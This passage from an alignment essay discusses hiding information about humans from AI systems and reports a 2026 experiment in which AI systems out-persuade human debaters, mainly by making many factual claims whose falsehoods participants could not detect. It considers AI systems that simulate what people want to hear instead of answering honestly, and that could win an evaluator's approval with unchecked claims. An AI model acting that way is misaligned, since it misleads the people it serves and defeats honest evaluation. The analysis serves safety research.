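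It may also be impossible to keep the information hidden. In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021), Christiano considered hiding it to stop an AI from learning to predict what a person would say instead of answering honestly. He doubted that this would prevent the kind of human simulator ARC later described, because questions and answers already contain enough information to infer how people understand the world. He was also uneasy about any safety method that depends on hiding a fixed set of facts from an AI that keeps getting more capable.

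These objections are strong for general-purpose assistants. A language model learns from human writing, so making it ignorant of people would require training it again from scratch. The proposal is more practical for an AI that designs materials or proves theorems, because its results can be checked without asking anyone what they like. Kumar and Garrabrant draw a similar contrast between training an AI in a computer-generated world and training it on human text and video. They add that developers should decide early whether to give an AI a human model, since such a model is worth having only if it is very good.

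### What persuasion experiments show

The best recent evidence of what AI can do to people's judgement comes from four experiments with 6,923 people, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Participants discussed a British policy question by text with either a person or an AI trying to change their mind, and weren't told which. They rated their agreement with the policy out of 100 before and after, and the researchers compared the change with the effect of a chat about something neutral.

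AI systems, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, shifted opinions by about 13 points. Members of the public shifted them by 4.7, professional canvassers by 6.9 and elite competitive debaters by 8.3. The debaters had researched the questions in advance and could win up to £1,000. After two days of coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them, the debaters reached 9.7 points, still 4.1 behind the AI in that experiment. In a separate test, each participant could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by about 21p, compared with about 7p for talking to a canvasser.

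The evidence suggests that the AI won by making more factual claims, rather than by working out each person's weak points. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, the number of factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the groups of people and AI systems, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

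The AI did benefit from a model of people in general. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed it to rely on information because earlier experiments had found this worked best. It also benefited from a common weakness, since participants could barely tell when a partner was making things up, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Not all of this persuasion was harmful. Some of the AI systems were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and a participant who changes her mind after hearing true and relevant facts may have corrected a mistake.

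The experiments provide much less evidence about modelling individuals, because they didn't compare an AI that had information about a participant with one that didn't. Every AI could respond to what the person wrote, and the slowed-down version may have understood its partners as well as the debaters did. Human persuaders who said they relied more on stories, their partner's values or careful listening were no more persuasive than those who said they relied on facts. That is weak evidence against tailoring, because the comparison mixes several techniques and depends on the persuaders' own descriptions of what they did.

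The AI's effect on participants' opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, by which time the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. But an evaluator usually gives her rating straight away, when the effect is largest. If she can't tell true claims from false ones, an AI seeking her approval might need to know very little about her as an individual.
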